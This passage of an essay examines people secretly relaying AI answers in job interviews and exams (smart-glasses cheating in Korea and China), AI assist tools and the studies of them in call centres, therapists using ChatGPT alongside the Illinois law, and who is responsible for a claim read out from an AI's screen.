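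Meta has instead tried a coding interview in which applicants may use an AI assistant. Flaschen also allows AI in her two-hour, in-person coding test, and almost everyone who took it in the past couple of years has used AI. But applicants must explain their thinking to her engineers and debug the code, and she would almost certainly reject someone who prompted an AI for answers to the engineers' live questions. Her test therefore covers both what applicants can build with AI and what they understand without it. For a software job, that seems better than banning AI or allowing it without restriction.

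Interviewers have also changed their questions. Dominick Prevete, another recruiter, asks machine-learning engineers to describe a model they put into use, from the business problem to the first time it failed. He finds that an AI tends to describe a smooth launch, while a real engineer remembers things breaking at two in the morning. His question will catch careless relayers, but a careful one can tell the AI to invent a failure. When a candidate's answers seemed too polished, Marshall Scabet, who recruits sales staff, had her respond to a customer's objections in a role play, and she did badly.

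Cheating may be harder when the interviewer watches the candidate work. PentesterLab (2026), a company that sells security-training exercises, recommends having candidates solve a problem on a shared screen so that the interviewer can see how they notice a mistake and recover from it. The company is advertising its own product, and it overstates its case when it claims that no tool can generate this process, since an AI can generate a plausible mistake. But acting out that mistake convincingly while the interviewer asks questions is much harder than reading a paragraph aloud.

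### Smart glasses and hidden cameras in exams

A candidate in a written exam has time to wait for an answer, so the harder part is getting the question out of the room and the answer back in. Smart glasses do this with a camera that captures the question and a display that shows the answer.

*AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds* (Jung, 2026) describes how a reporter in a Seoul optician's shop tried AI glasses made by the Chinese company Rokid on four questions from a mock College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), South Korea's university entrance exam. Within ten seconds, four correct answers appeared in the lenses, with explanations. A calculus question took under two seconds.

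The reporter acknowledged that five questions in a shop were a demonstration, not a measure of accuracy. The glasses failed to read the page once, and sometimes they stopped until they were given a new command. The reporter didn't test whether they would keep working for half an hour on a single instruction, or whether the battery would last that long. They would probably do worse in a silent exam hall, where a candidate can't repeat a command aloud or hold the paper up to the light. But they could change a result without answering every question, and they are easy to get. They cost 999,000 won (about $750), and one service rents them from 9,900 won a day.

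Five people had already tried using smart glasses in South Korea's state-run qualification exams in 2026, according to figures the agency in charge disclosed in October. Four wore Rokid glasses and one wore Meta glasses. That month, students also used smart glasses in essay-based entrance exams at Yonsei University and the University of Seoul.

Light or heat from the glasses has helped expose some users. At South China Agricultural University in Guangzhou, invigilators noticed a green light in a student's lenses about ten minutes into an exam on 1 July 2026. He had been photographing the questions by touching the frame near his temple. Dunya News' *AI smart glasses cheating attempt foiled during university exam in China* (2026), citing China News Weekly, adds that he had covered the frame's camera indicator light, but the display still glowed at certain angles. In Taiwan, proctors at a medical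 school's entrance exam saw an applicant staring oddly at the paper and found that the frame of the glasses was warm.

Han Won-seok cheated on South Korea's 2026 tax accountant exam by photographing the questions with a miniature camera, sending them to an AI and reading the answers on a smartphone. He answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage in April, and was the overall top scorer after the written second stage in July. *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026) reports that the four proctors who supervised him had noticed nothing suspicious, and that the agency running the exam at first found no concrete evidence against him.

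Han was exposed because he boasted about his scores in an online forum for tax accountants. He said he had passed through self-study, and professionals replied that such a score was "close to impossible". On 15 November he confessed on his lawyer's YouTube channel. The Straits Times' *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that his top score was "not the result of fair effort". He also admitted using the same method in the first stage of an exam for public accountants. Police questioned him two days later, and The Korea Times' *Top scorer of tax accountant exam apologizes for cheating before police questioning* (2026) reports that he did not say whether he had acted alone. Someone who used his method but passed with an ordinary score might have escaped suspicion and now be preparing other people's tax returns.

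England has longer-running figures, but they cover devices rather than AI use. Ofqual, the exam regulator, reports in *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) that exam boards penalised students in 5,025 malpractice cases in summer 2025 across GCSEs and A levels, the main school qualifications. Of these cases, 2,225 involved phones or other communication devices. Bringing a device into the exam room is an offence even if the student never looks at it. About 55% of the students penalised for this lost marks, 24% lost a qualification or the chance to complete one, and most of the rest got a warning. Ofqual counts misuse of AI separately, under plagiarism, and recorded about 100 cases. 0.3% of students received a penalty of any kind.

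Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, nevertheless sees a growing threat. Ofqual's *Cheating in exams with high-tech smart devices poses growing threat* announced a podcast in June 2026 in which he said that spectacles showing text inside the lens "might be" the next problem. The two Korean language-test cases had happened the month before.

### The Korean entrance exam of 19 November 2026

Han confessed four days before more than half a million people sat the CSAT (The Korea Herald, *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns*, 2026). The government had already planned to post one person at each of 1,312 test sites to look for smart glasses, though without radio-frequency detectors (Jung, *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating*, 2026). After the confession, it also had mobile carriers switch off public Wi-Fi within 100 metres of every site and allowed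 students to bring only graphite pencils. But nobody could block private routers or phone hotspots in bulk (Jhoo, *Wi-Fi blocked near test sites, only pencils allowed as gov't guards CSAT*, 2026).

During the day, the government also sent phones nationwide three emergency alerts loud enough to sound even on muted handsets. The alerts exposed 54 people. Officials found another 52 by other means and caught five using a device, for a total of 111, according to The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026). *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown* (Jung, 2026) describes those five: one candidate had smart glasses, one had a miniature camera and wireless earphones, one photographed the exam paper with a phone, and two used phones in the toilets.

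The 111 cases amount to fewer than one per 4,500 candidates, but they don't show how many people relayed AI answers. Most of the 111 had a banned device with them, and some may have forgotten to hand in a phone. The count may also miss people, because the alerts detect only phones that are switched on and connected. Staff at every site monitored Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals for devices that the alerts would miss, but the Wi-Fi monitoring had found only two people when the ministry published its first count that evening. The education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, had said he could not guarantee that officials would detect all AI-assisted cheating.

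The precautions burdened honest candidates. *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026) reports that Shin Ha-seong feared proctors would mistake his ordinary horn-rimmed glasses for smart ones and had heard of people switching to metal frames. Another student, Yong Ye-jun, said the rules changed so often that week that he didn't know what to pack. Proctors put stickers over buttons that might conceal a camera. *How AI cheating fears are reshaping college entrance exams* (Jung, 2026) describes universities adopting similar methods, including disposable aprons and metal detectors, for their own essay exams over the following two weekends.

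The day after the CSAT, President Lee Jae Myung called for a swift overhaul of national testing. One proposal would add written answers to the exam, which relies on multiple choice. Moon Hyung-nam of the Korea AI Education Association told Jung (2026), in *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny*, that this would do little to stop people relaying AI answers, because AI can write essays too. October's cases at Yonsei and Seoul support his point. Park Joo-ho, a university president, wants to decide first whether the CSAT should show that students have mastered the school curriculum or determine who gets into which university. That question has to be settled before anyone decides which tools to allow, though settling it won't solve the security problem. Even a little undetected help is unacceptable in an exam that ranks half a million people for scarce places, though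 it might be tolerable in one that certifies basic mastery.

### Switching off AI features during China's entrance exam

China's exam authorities tried to stop AI tools from supplying answers during the gaokao, the university entrance exam that more than ten million people take each year. The education ministry treats bringing smart glasses into the exam room as cheating, even if they are switched off, and People's Daily Online's *Multiple regions update gaokao security rules, smart glasses banned* (2026) describes tighter checks at the door. AI companies also disabled some features during the exam in 2025 and 2026.

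In *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, the journalists 伍 and 霍 (2026) tested whether chatbots would answer questions from a photo during the gaokao. On 7 June, the first day, they stood outside an exam site in Shenzhen and sent a picture of a mock paper to Doubao, a popular chatbot. On one phone, it replied that the feature was closed during the exam for fairness and would reopen after each session. On another, it rejected the image. Once the exam had started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also declined to answer. The test used a single picture, so it doesn't show whether typing the question or photographing half of it would have worked. Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, reports that the search company Baidu said before the exam that it had received no notice of restrictions on its chatbot.

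In *연이은 부정행위 AI업계도 '난감'* (최, 2026), Korean AI companies say they can't easily do the same. They say a chatbot cannot distinguish cheating from studying, because an exam question may also appear in a practice book. An exam body could give the companies its questions to compare against, but matches would be less reliable if a user photographed only part of a question or read it aloud, and the companies would have to monitor what all their users typed.

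The Chinese companies avoided that problem by refusing everyone for a few hours, whether or not they were cheating, including the journalists, who only had a mock paper. That is tolerable for one national exam at fixed hours, but it would be a poor way to protect licensing exams held throughout the year, let alone job interviews, which take place throughout every working day. A shutdown also doesn't affect people who run a downloadable model on their own computer.

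### Are these tools like calculators?

Lee is right that people objected to calculators and then got used to them. But the change came about because schools and exam boards decided where calculators were allowed, not because candidates used them secretly. In England, candidates may use a calculator in two of the three GCSE mathematics papers but not in the other. This history supports asking employers to change their tests, but gives little support to secretly defeating the current ones.

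Lee also assumes that a live AI helps the way a calculator does. A calculator carries out one step, and the user still has to see that the problem calls for division and know which numbers to divide. Cluely takes in the whole question and returns a finished reply, which the user only has to read out. Checking a single fact during the interview, as Marta might with a legal deadline, is much more like using a calculator.

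This difference doesn't settle the argument, because many developers now hand whole tasks to a coding assistant with their employer's approval. Lee's argument is stronger here. If a developer will use AI every day, a puzzle she must solve from memory may predict little about her work, even when nobody cheats. At work, she will be able to run the code, ask a colleague to review it and undo a mistake. Her employer has good reason to test how well she divides a problem up for an AI and notices when its solution is wrong.

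Such a test works only if some applicants do better on it than others. When an AI can solve the task from one prompt, every applicant submits roughly the same program, and the interviewer still puts the chance that any one of them is capable at 50%. An employer who allows AI therefore has to set a harder task or, as Flaschen does, question applicants about their solutions.

Surgeons need to show what they will do when they have seconds to act and both hands occupied. In an oral exam, an examiner might describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses during a routine operation, ask the candidate what she would do, and then add that her first measure has failed. If she relays an AI's answer, it may be medically perfect and still not show how she would act under that pressure. In a real operation, the patient is unconscious and can't question her decision, and nobody can undo it the next day.

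A defender of the calculator argument could reply that operating theatres will have AI too, and that a surgeon who ignored good advice would be a worse surgeon. That may well be right, and it would justify an additional test in which candidates work with the system they will use. But a surgeon still needs knowledge of her own to recognise when the advice doesn't fit the patient. If AI became so reliable that a surgeon's own judgement only made things worse, examiners should stop testing that judgement and test whatever she still contributes. The examiners would have to make that decision themselves, openly and on evidence about patients, rather than have a candidate make it for them by wearing an earpiece.

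Whether an exam or interview should allow AI depends not on occupation alone but on whether the person will have the tool when doing the work, and enough time and knowledge to check its output. A surgeon planning an operation for next month can look things up and consult colleagues, so an exam that made her recite drug doses from memory would test the wrong thing. A developer who must restore a hospital's computer system at night, when the AI service is also down, needs to be able to work without help.

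The manifesto ends with the claim that nobody is cheating once everybody does it. This addresses only the complaint about unfairness, and only partly as long as some people can afford better tools than others. If all applicants relayed AI output, interviewers would no longer be fooled, but they would also learn nothing about the applicants from their answers. An employer who wanted the AI's answers could subscribe to it for $20 a month instead of hiring the applicant. Until everyone relays, each person who does so secretly puts those who don't at a disadvantage.

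Cluely's hidden window also weakens Lee's comparison. A candidate uses a permitted calculator in plain view, whereas a window that the interviewer can't see is useful mainly when she would object to it.

### Who bears the consequences

Relaying AI answers in a software interview mostly affects the people involved. An applicant who is found out loses the offer, as Lee did. If she isn't caught and gets the job, the employer pays her salary while it finds out what she can do, but code review should catch some of her mistakes, and the company can dismiss her. She may do reasonably well if she has the same AI at work. The person who should have had the job is also harmed, and will probably never know it.

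When a surgeon cheats in her oral exam, her patients bear most of the risk. The hospital that employs her relies on a certificate from an exam it didn't see, so the error can go unnoticed for a long time. Once it was found, the exam board would have to withdraw the certificate and perhaps check other results, and the public would have reason to doubt the other surgeons it certified. Tax clients of someone like Han face a similar but smaller risk.

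School exam boards bear much of the burden of preventing cheating. In *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*, Bauckham wrote that grades should "accurately reflect each student's own level of achievement" and reminded the boards that they are responsible, individually and together, for making sure schools enforce exam security. He asked them to strengthen their arrangements and make full use of their penalties.

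Those penalties fall on students. In South Korea, candidates found with AI smart glasses lose their results and cannot sit the exam the following year, according to Jung's *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure* (2026). The government wants to ban people who cheat with AI for up to ten years. The ministry intends to decide the 111 cases before it releases scores on 11 December, and police may investigate the more serious ones. A ten-year ban is very harsh for an 18-year-old, particularly if officials apply it to someone who carried a device but never used it.

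Toolmakers have borne much less responsibility. The Chinese chatbot companies turned off some features for a few hours. One person in the Korean AI industry told 최 that exam bodies should set the rules, supervise candidates and judge each case, while AI companies restrict answers within agreed limits and device makers provide ways to check or disable recording and outside connections. This would leave most of the work to exam bodies, which suits the industry, but it is right to include device makers. The student in Guangzhou covered the warning lamp on his glasses. An invigilator might not notice that, but the manufacturer could build a camera that stops working when the lamp is blocked.

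## Sales calls, customer support and therapy: when the words come with the job

Call-centre employers install the AI tool themselves, whereas a job candidate who relays an AI's answers usually has to hide the tool from the interviewer. The employer is therefore the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI tool to use, and it may track how often each worker says what the screen suggests. Customers call a support line to get a correct answer, not to test the worker's knowledge, so relaying doesn't defeat the purpose as it does in an exam. They also need a worker who can depart from the screen when it shows a wrong answer.

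*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) describes a call centre where workers take a caller's details, look up a standardised response and deliver it. Live-assistance software looks up the response for them and can also compose a new one.

### How the software listens, suggests and scores

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), researchers at the software company Salesforce, built SalesCopilot, an assistant for insurance sales calls. The system keeps the last 60 seconds of the call's transcript, and a language model checks it for product questions. When it detects one, the system searches a database of policies by keyword and with a query written by the model. The model then turns the results into an answer of two to four sentences, which appears on a card on the worker's screen with the customer's question, the answer's source and a confidence score.

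On 20 test questions, the system took an average of 2.8 seconds to produce an answer, while staff searching by hand took between 25 and 65 seconds. The 2.8 seconds exclude the time taken to transcribe the speech and detect that the customer has finished talking. More importantly, the researchers measured speed and whether the system noticed each question, but not whether its answers were correct. A worker could check the source on the card, but that would bring back the pause the software is meant to remove.

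Some products also guide how a worker behaves on the call. Balto's *Best AI Tools for Real-Time Agent Assist on Sales Calls in 2026*, a guide that lists Balto's own product first, advertises live prompts and automated quality scoring based on the same "shared behavioral standards". Other software advises a salesperson when to give up. Harvard's summary of *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* describes a model that follows the transcript and decides whether to end the call. Over 94% of the 11,627 calls in the study failed, and the researchers estimated that quitting at the right moments could raise expected sales by more than 30%.

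Managers have time to review only a small fraction of calls, but a language model can score them all. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rate a worker's strengths, such as empathy, clarity and patience, from 0 to 100.

Scoring staff on how many AI suggestions they use can turn those suggestions into instructions. Suppose 95 of every 100 suggestions are right. A worker who reads out all 100 gets full marks, while a colleague who corrects the five wrong ones gets 95. Unless a supervisor looks into why the colleague departed from the screen, she loses marks for the corrections the company most needed her to make.

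An employer can create the same pressure without scoring the use of suggestions. If pay depends on the number of calls, a worker who stops to check an answer loses money. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) summarises research on call-centre staff who work with AI, reporting that the systems often require strict adherence to protocols and flag errors automatically, and that workers may feel constantly watched and less free to decide for themselves. A worker isn't really free to ignore suggestions if doing so costs her part of her wages, even if the vendor can truthfully say that its product only makes suggestions. An employer that wants her to use her judgement has to reward her for departing from the suggestions when that is justified, or at least not penalise her for it.

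### What happened when support staff got suggestions

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of such a tool. It followed 5,172 support staff who worked, directly or through contractors, for a large American business-software company. Most were in the Philippines and helped small American businesses by text chat, in sessions that averaged 40 minutes. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its vendor had adapted an OpenAI language model using past conversations, marking those from top performers so that the suggestions would reflect their methods.

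The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 workers received it during the study. This let the researchers compare each worker's change in output with that of colleagues who didn't yet have the tool. Managers chose who got it first, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. However, the 22 workers who got the tool in a randomised pilot improved by similar amounts.

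On average, the tool raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced staff improved by about 30%. Workers with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who lacked it. The most skilled workers gained little or no productivity, and both the share of problems they solved and their customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these workers or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

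Workers were free to ignore the tool's suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. The vendor counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. Productivity rose about 10% among the fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and nearly 25% among the fifth who followed the most. Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gain, but workers who stood to benefit more may also have been more willing to follow them.

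Staff followed more suggestions over time, and top performers increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. These bonuses usually depended on speed and the share of problems solved, and none was reported for following suggestions. The researchers couldn't tell whether staff had come to value the advice or to rely on it too much.

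Copying a reply can also teach the person who copies it. When the software broke down, staff who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. The improvement was clear among staff who had followed its suggestions closely, but those who had often ignored them showed none. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that relaying text can train workers, at least when they have time to read what they send and see how the customer responds.

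### Newer trials

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised test at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support staff, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution. Workers could send its text with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

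On an average day, staff sent an unedited suggestion in about 22% of their chats and an edited one in 7%. As they got used to the tool over the four weeks, unedited use rose steadily, while edited use stayed about the same. Some of the unedited messages may have needed no changes, and the figures don't measure how carefully staff read them before clicking.

Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers rated the service slightly higher, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But the assistant did not change how often they returned with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. An employer that looked only at ratings would conclude that the tool had improved the service, even though it had not solved more problems.

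Customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with brief agreement. Perhaps a quick diagnosis saved them the trouble of explaining, or perhaps they agreed to diagnoses they would otherwise have questioned. The number of repeat contacts didn't change, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

As in the American study, the best staff did worse with the tool. Ratings fell among the fifth of staff who had been rated highest beforehand, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba's staff handled between two and three chats at once on average, and top performers spent longer away from each customer when they used the tool. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a way of working that had served these people well. If so, requiring everyone to use it may harm the service that the best staff provide.

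According to Harvard's summary of another field experiment, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, suggested replies help most in certain kinds of chat, such as those with customers who are thinking of leaving. All three studies concern typed conversations, where a worker can rewrite a poor suggestion without leaving the customer in silence. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026), a trial registered in May, may provide evidence from phone calls. A large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls. The researchers plan to study what happens to the customers' businesses as well as the company's sales, but have not yet published results.

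### Does an AI's persuasiveness carry over to the person relaying it?

Salespeople want to persuade customers as well as inform them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In text conversations about British policy, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them.

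In another of the experiments, each participant talked with either an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

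In the policy debates, the AI's advantage appeared to come from the amount of information it could deliver, so these results may support giving every salesperson an AI to read from less strongly than they seem to. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been through a coaching programme, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

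A salesperson on the phone couldn't match the unrestricted AI. At 150 words a minute, she would need about two minutes to read out a 294-word reply, and few customers would listen for that long. But she is faster than the debaters, since she can say 54 words in about 20 seconds. She may be limited by how many facts she can remember on a call, and an AI could supply those. The experiments therefore don't show how much a model would help her in speech. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople may do better than the people they tested, and that rapport may matter more in spoken conversation.

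The findings apply more directly to text chat. A worker who can send a suggestion with one click can pass on long replies almost as fast as the AI writes them, unless she stops to check them. Checking would slow her down and might lose her sales, but customers may need her to do it because they probably won't notice false claims themselves. In the policy conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

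Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading is less reassuring for sales, because a customer who signs a contract during the call is still bound by it after the persuasion wears off.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to keep a person on the line even if she adds nothing to the words. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient staff did when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. Disclosing this early cut purchases by more than 79.7%. A human relayer would probably avoid that reaction, since the customer hears a person. The reaction may not be universal, though, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

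### The soundboard dispute

American regulators have already had to decide whether a sales call counts as a human conversation when a call-centre worker listens to the customer but answers by playing recorded clips. With this method, called soundboard technology, the worker tries a clip first and can speak directly if it doesn't answer the question, according to the law firm WBK.

The Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a company to get a consumer's written consent before making a sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message", known as a robocall. In 2009, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff decided that soundboard calls were exempt from this requirement because the technology allowed a two-way conversation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal court upholds FTC opinion applying TSR robocall consent requirement* (2017).

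The FTC's staff reversed their position in November 2016. The agency had received many complaints from people who hadn't got appropriate answers, even when they asked to speak to a live agent, and had learned that operators often handled several calls at once. The district court's opinion, on Justia, quotes the staff as writing that companies were widely using soundboards in a way that was not "a normal, continuous, two-way conversation" with a live person. The staff gave the industry until 12 May 2017 to comply.

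The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued. It argued that the staff's letter was in effect a new rule, which the agency could not make without first inviting public comment, and that the letter unconstitutionally restricted speech, as Orrick's *D.C. Circuit rejects challenge to FTC’s 2016 staff letter on soundboard technology* (2018) explains. The district court sided with the FTC in 2017. It held that any restriction on speech was neutral because it depended on who was calling whom, not on what they said, according to the National Law Review.

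In April 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case for a different reason, with one judge dissenting. The court held that the letter expressed only the staff's view and did not bind the commission, so it was not a final decision that a court could review. The court therefore never ruled on whether soundboard calls were robocalls. FTC staff told marketers that the staff's message had not changed, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit rejects challenge to FTC opinion applying TSR robocall consent requirement* (2018) notes. When the association asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the government opposed the request in the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019).

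The staff opinion is a weak legal precedent for live relay because it concerns recordings, and a worker who reads an AI's text aloud isn't playing one. The staff's reasoning is more useful. They did not accept that a live person at the controls was enough, and they considered whether customers got suitable answers and whether the operator was paying attention to them. A language model can answer an unexpected question far better than a fixed set of clips can, so the complaint about unsuitable answers applies less to live relay. The concern about attention remains, particularly where workers handle several chats at once. Companies could also approve soundboard clips in advance, as they can call-centre scripts.

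### Therapists who used ChatGPT, and the Illinois law

In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that some therapists were secretly using ChatGPT with their patients. One did so during an online session, and his patient, Declan, found out when the therapist accidentally shared his screen. "He was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT," Declan said. Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* also quotes this remark. The therapist relayed the answers live but not verbatim, summarising them or picking from them. Declan could see the suggestions too, and began to voice them before his therapist did.

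Other therapists in the report used AI to write emails and messages. That could upset patients just as much, but those therapists had time to read a draft and reject it. Michigan Public (2026) describes an AI note-taking product called Berries that records a session and drafts a clinical note, which the therapist can also edit or discard. An error in the note could still affect later treatment, but the software doesn't supply the therapist's side of the conversation.

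Illinois wrote a similar distinction into law with the General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025. It lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping notes. The patient must agree in writing before the software records or transcribes a session for supplementary support. The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the system produces.

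The Act bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". Therapists must review and approve any treatment plans or recommendations that AI generates. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling and peer support, and its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

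The Act allows therapists to use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and it defines both to exclude communication with the patient as part of therapy. That communication includes offering reassurance, reflecting a patient's feelings back to them and suggesting strategies. Supplying a therapist with things to say during a session therefore appears to fall outside the permitted uses, even though someone in the position of Declan's therapist could argue that he complied because he did all the talking and reviewed each recommendation by choosing which ones to use.

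The ban has a drawback. When a therapist doesn't know how to respond to a patient, an AI may give her a good idea, but the Act seems to prevent her from using it at that moment, even if the patient agrees. Lawmakers may also have wanted to protect jobs as well as patients. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a statement that the law would also protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers.

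### What customers and patients are owed

Sales and support workers owe customers accurate information about the product and its price, and a competent attempt to solve their problems, but not normally their own wording. If an insurance worker correctly reads out how much a customer must pay towards a claim, it doesn't matter to her that the sentence came from SalesCopilot. If the sentence is wrong, she needs someone who can correct it, and she may have a claim against the company. She may also be entitled to know that software is monitoring the call.

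A therapist owes a patient attention, judgement and confidentiality. Declan's therapist had less attention to give while typing into ChatGPT and reading its answers, and he shared what Declan had told him in confidence with a service Declan hadn't agreed to use. Declan would not have received what he was paying for even if every answer had been sensible.

Patients might prefer the AI's words, since participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. If relayed replies helped patients recover, that would be a strong reason to allow them with the patient's consent. But patients could rate the replies highly without recovering, just as Alibaba's customers gave higher ratings without having more of their problems solved. Those customers also said less, which does little harm in a chat about a refund. Brief replies of agreement would do much more harm in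 therapy, because a therapist depends on what the patient says.

A therapist who is stuck can instead consult a colleague between sessions, or an AI if the patient has agreed, and evaluate the advice before she next sees the patient. The patient still benefits from the advice, and the therapist doesn't have to divide her attention while the patient is talking.

The difference between customers and patients isn't absolute. A patient who wants to move an appointment needs only a correct time, and Illinois allows AI to draft the message giving it. A customer deciding how much life insurance to buy may depend on the salesperson's judgement and be unable to check it. Another might ask whether a policy covers funeral costs and mention that her husband died last week. SalesCopilot would treat this as a product question and put the answer on the salesperson's screen. The salesperson should be free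 to respond to the death first, even if the employer scores staff on how quickly they read out the answer.

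## Whose statement is it?

In a hypothetical case, Owen sells portable heaters over the phone. A customer asks whether she can leave one running all night in her son's bedroom, and an AI tool puts an answer on his screen: "Yes, it's safe to leave on overnight. It switches itself off if anything covers it." Owen reads this out, and she buys the heater. The heater has no such feature; the AI tool made it up. One night a blanket slides onto the heater and starts a fire.

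Owen might protest that he never claimed anything and only read what was on the screen. In Goffman's terms, he would be admitting that he was the animator but denying that he was the principal. Whether he is right depends on what it takes to make a claim, which philosophers and courts have studied mostly in cases where the source was human.

### What a claim commits the speaker to

Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance an assertion, a claim that something is the case, but one influential group explains it by the commitments the speaker takes on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces part of this idea to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, for whom a speaker vouches for the truth of what he says and accepts blame if it is false, unless he has a good excuse. For Robert Brandom, the speaker must defend the claim if someone properly challenges it, and he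 licenses his listener to claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane adds that the speaker can meet a challenge by giving grounds, or sometimes by referring the challenger to someone else whose assertion he relied on. Otherwise he can escape the commitment only by withdrawing the claim.

Owen's customer could treat him as having taken on all of this. She could ask how he knew about the switch, tell her sister that the heater was safe, and refer her sister's questions to him. If the claim proved false, she could blame him.

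None of these commitments requires Owen to believe what he said. A liar makes an assertion without believing it, which is why we can accuse him of lying. So Owen could have made a claim about the heater even though he had no opinion about it.

Whether Owen should have made the claim is a separate question. The encyclopedia describes experiments about a woman named Maria, who wrongly thinks she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. John Turri asked people whether Maria should tell a guest that she has the watch, and most said no. When later researchers asked whether such a statement was permissible, most people accepted a false one if the speaker had good reason to believe it, but not if the speaker had only a hunch. Maria knew that her inventory was occasionally wrong, much as Owen may know that his software is. How much we should blame him depends partly on how reliable he had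 reason to think it was. But if Maria told her guest that she had the watch, she would be making a claim, even though she took it from a list, and the same seems true of what Owen said about his heater.

### Is the relayer a spokesperson?

Some people deliberately say things without claiming them. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, analyses spokespersons, who make claims for someone else. In 2017 Kevin Lewis read out a statement denying that Barack Obama or any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of an American citizen. On Ludwig's account, Obama made that claim through Lewis, who did not make it in his own voice. Nobody expects a spokesperson to believe the statement or have evidence for it, and if it is a lie, the person he represents is the liar.

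This would be a good defence if Owen were the AI's spokesperson, but he doesn't meet Ludwig's conditions for being one. The person represented, the principal, must authorise the spokesperson to speak for him. The audience must understand the practice of speaking through others and know that this person is the spokesperson. Owen's customer didn't know an AI was involved. The AI also didn't appoint Owen to commit it to anything, and it had no way of keeping such a commitment.

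The word "I" also works differently, because listeners take it to mean the person speaking. Ludwig points out that if Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", people would have thought he was talking about himself. When Marta told her interviewer "I would repay the full amount", she likewise meant herself, although a model had written the sentence. If Owen had also read "I have one in my daughter's room" from his screen, the customer would have pictured Owen's daughter, and Owen would have known at once whether that was true.

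Owen is more plausibly a spokesperson for the heater company. The customer knows that he works there, and the company authorised him to answer questions about its products. The company therefore claimed, through him, that the heater was safe. Ludwig allows a principal to disavow anything that exceeds the spokesperson's authority, as well as details more specific than the principal intended. The company could try to disown the sentence about the switch on these grounds, since nobody there intended it. But the company gave Owen the tool so that he could answer such questions, and a feature that prevents fires is too important to count as a detail.

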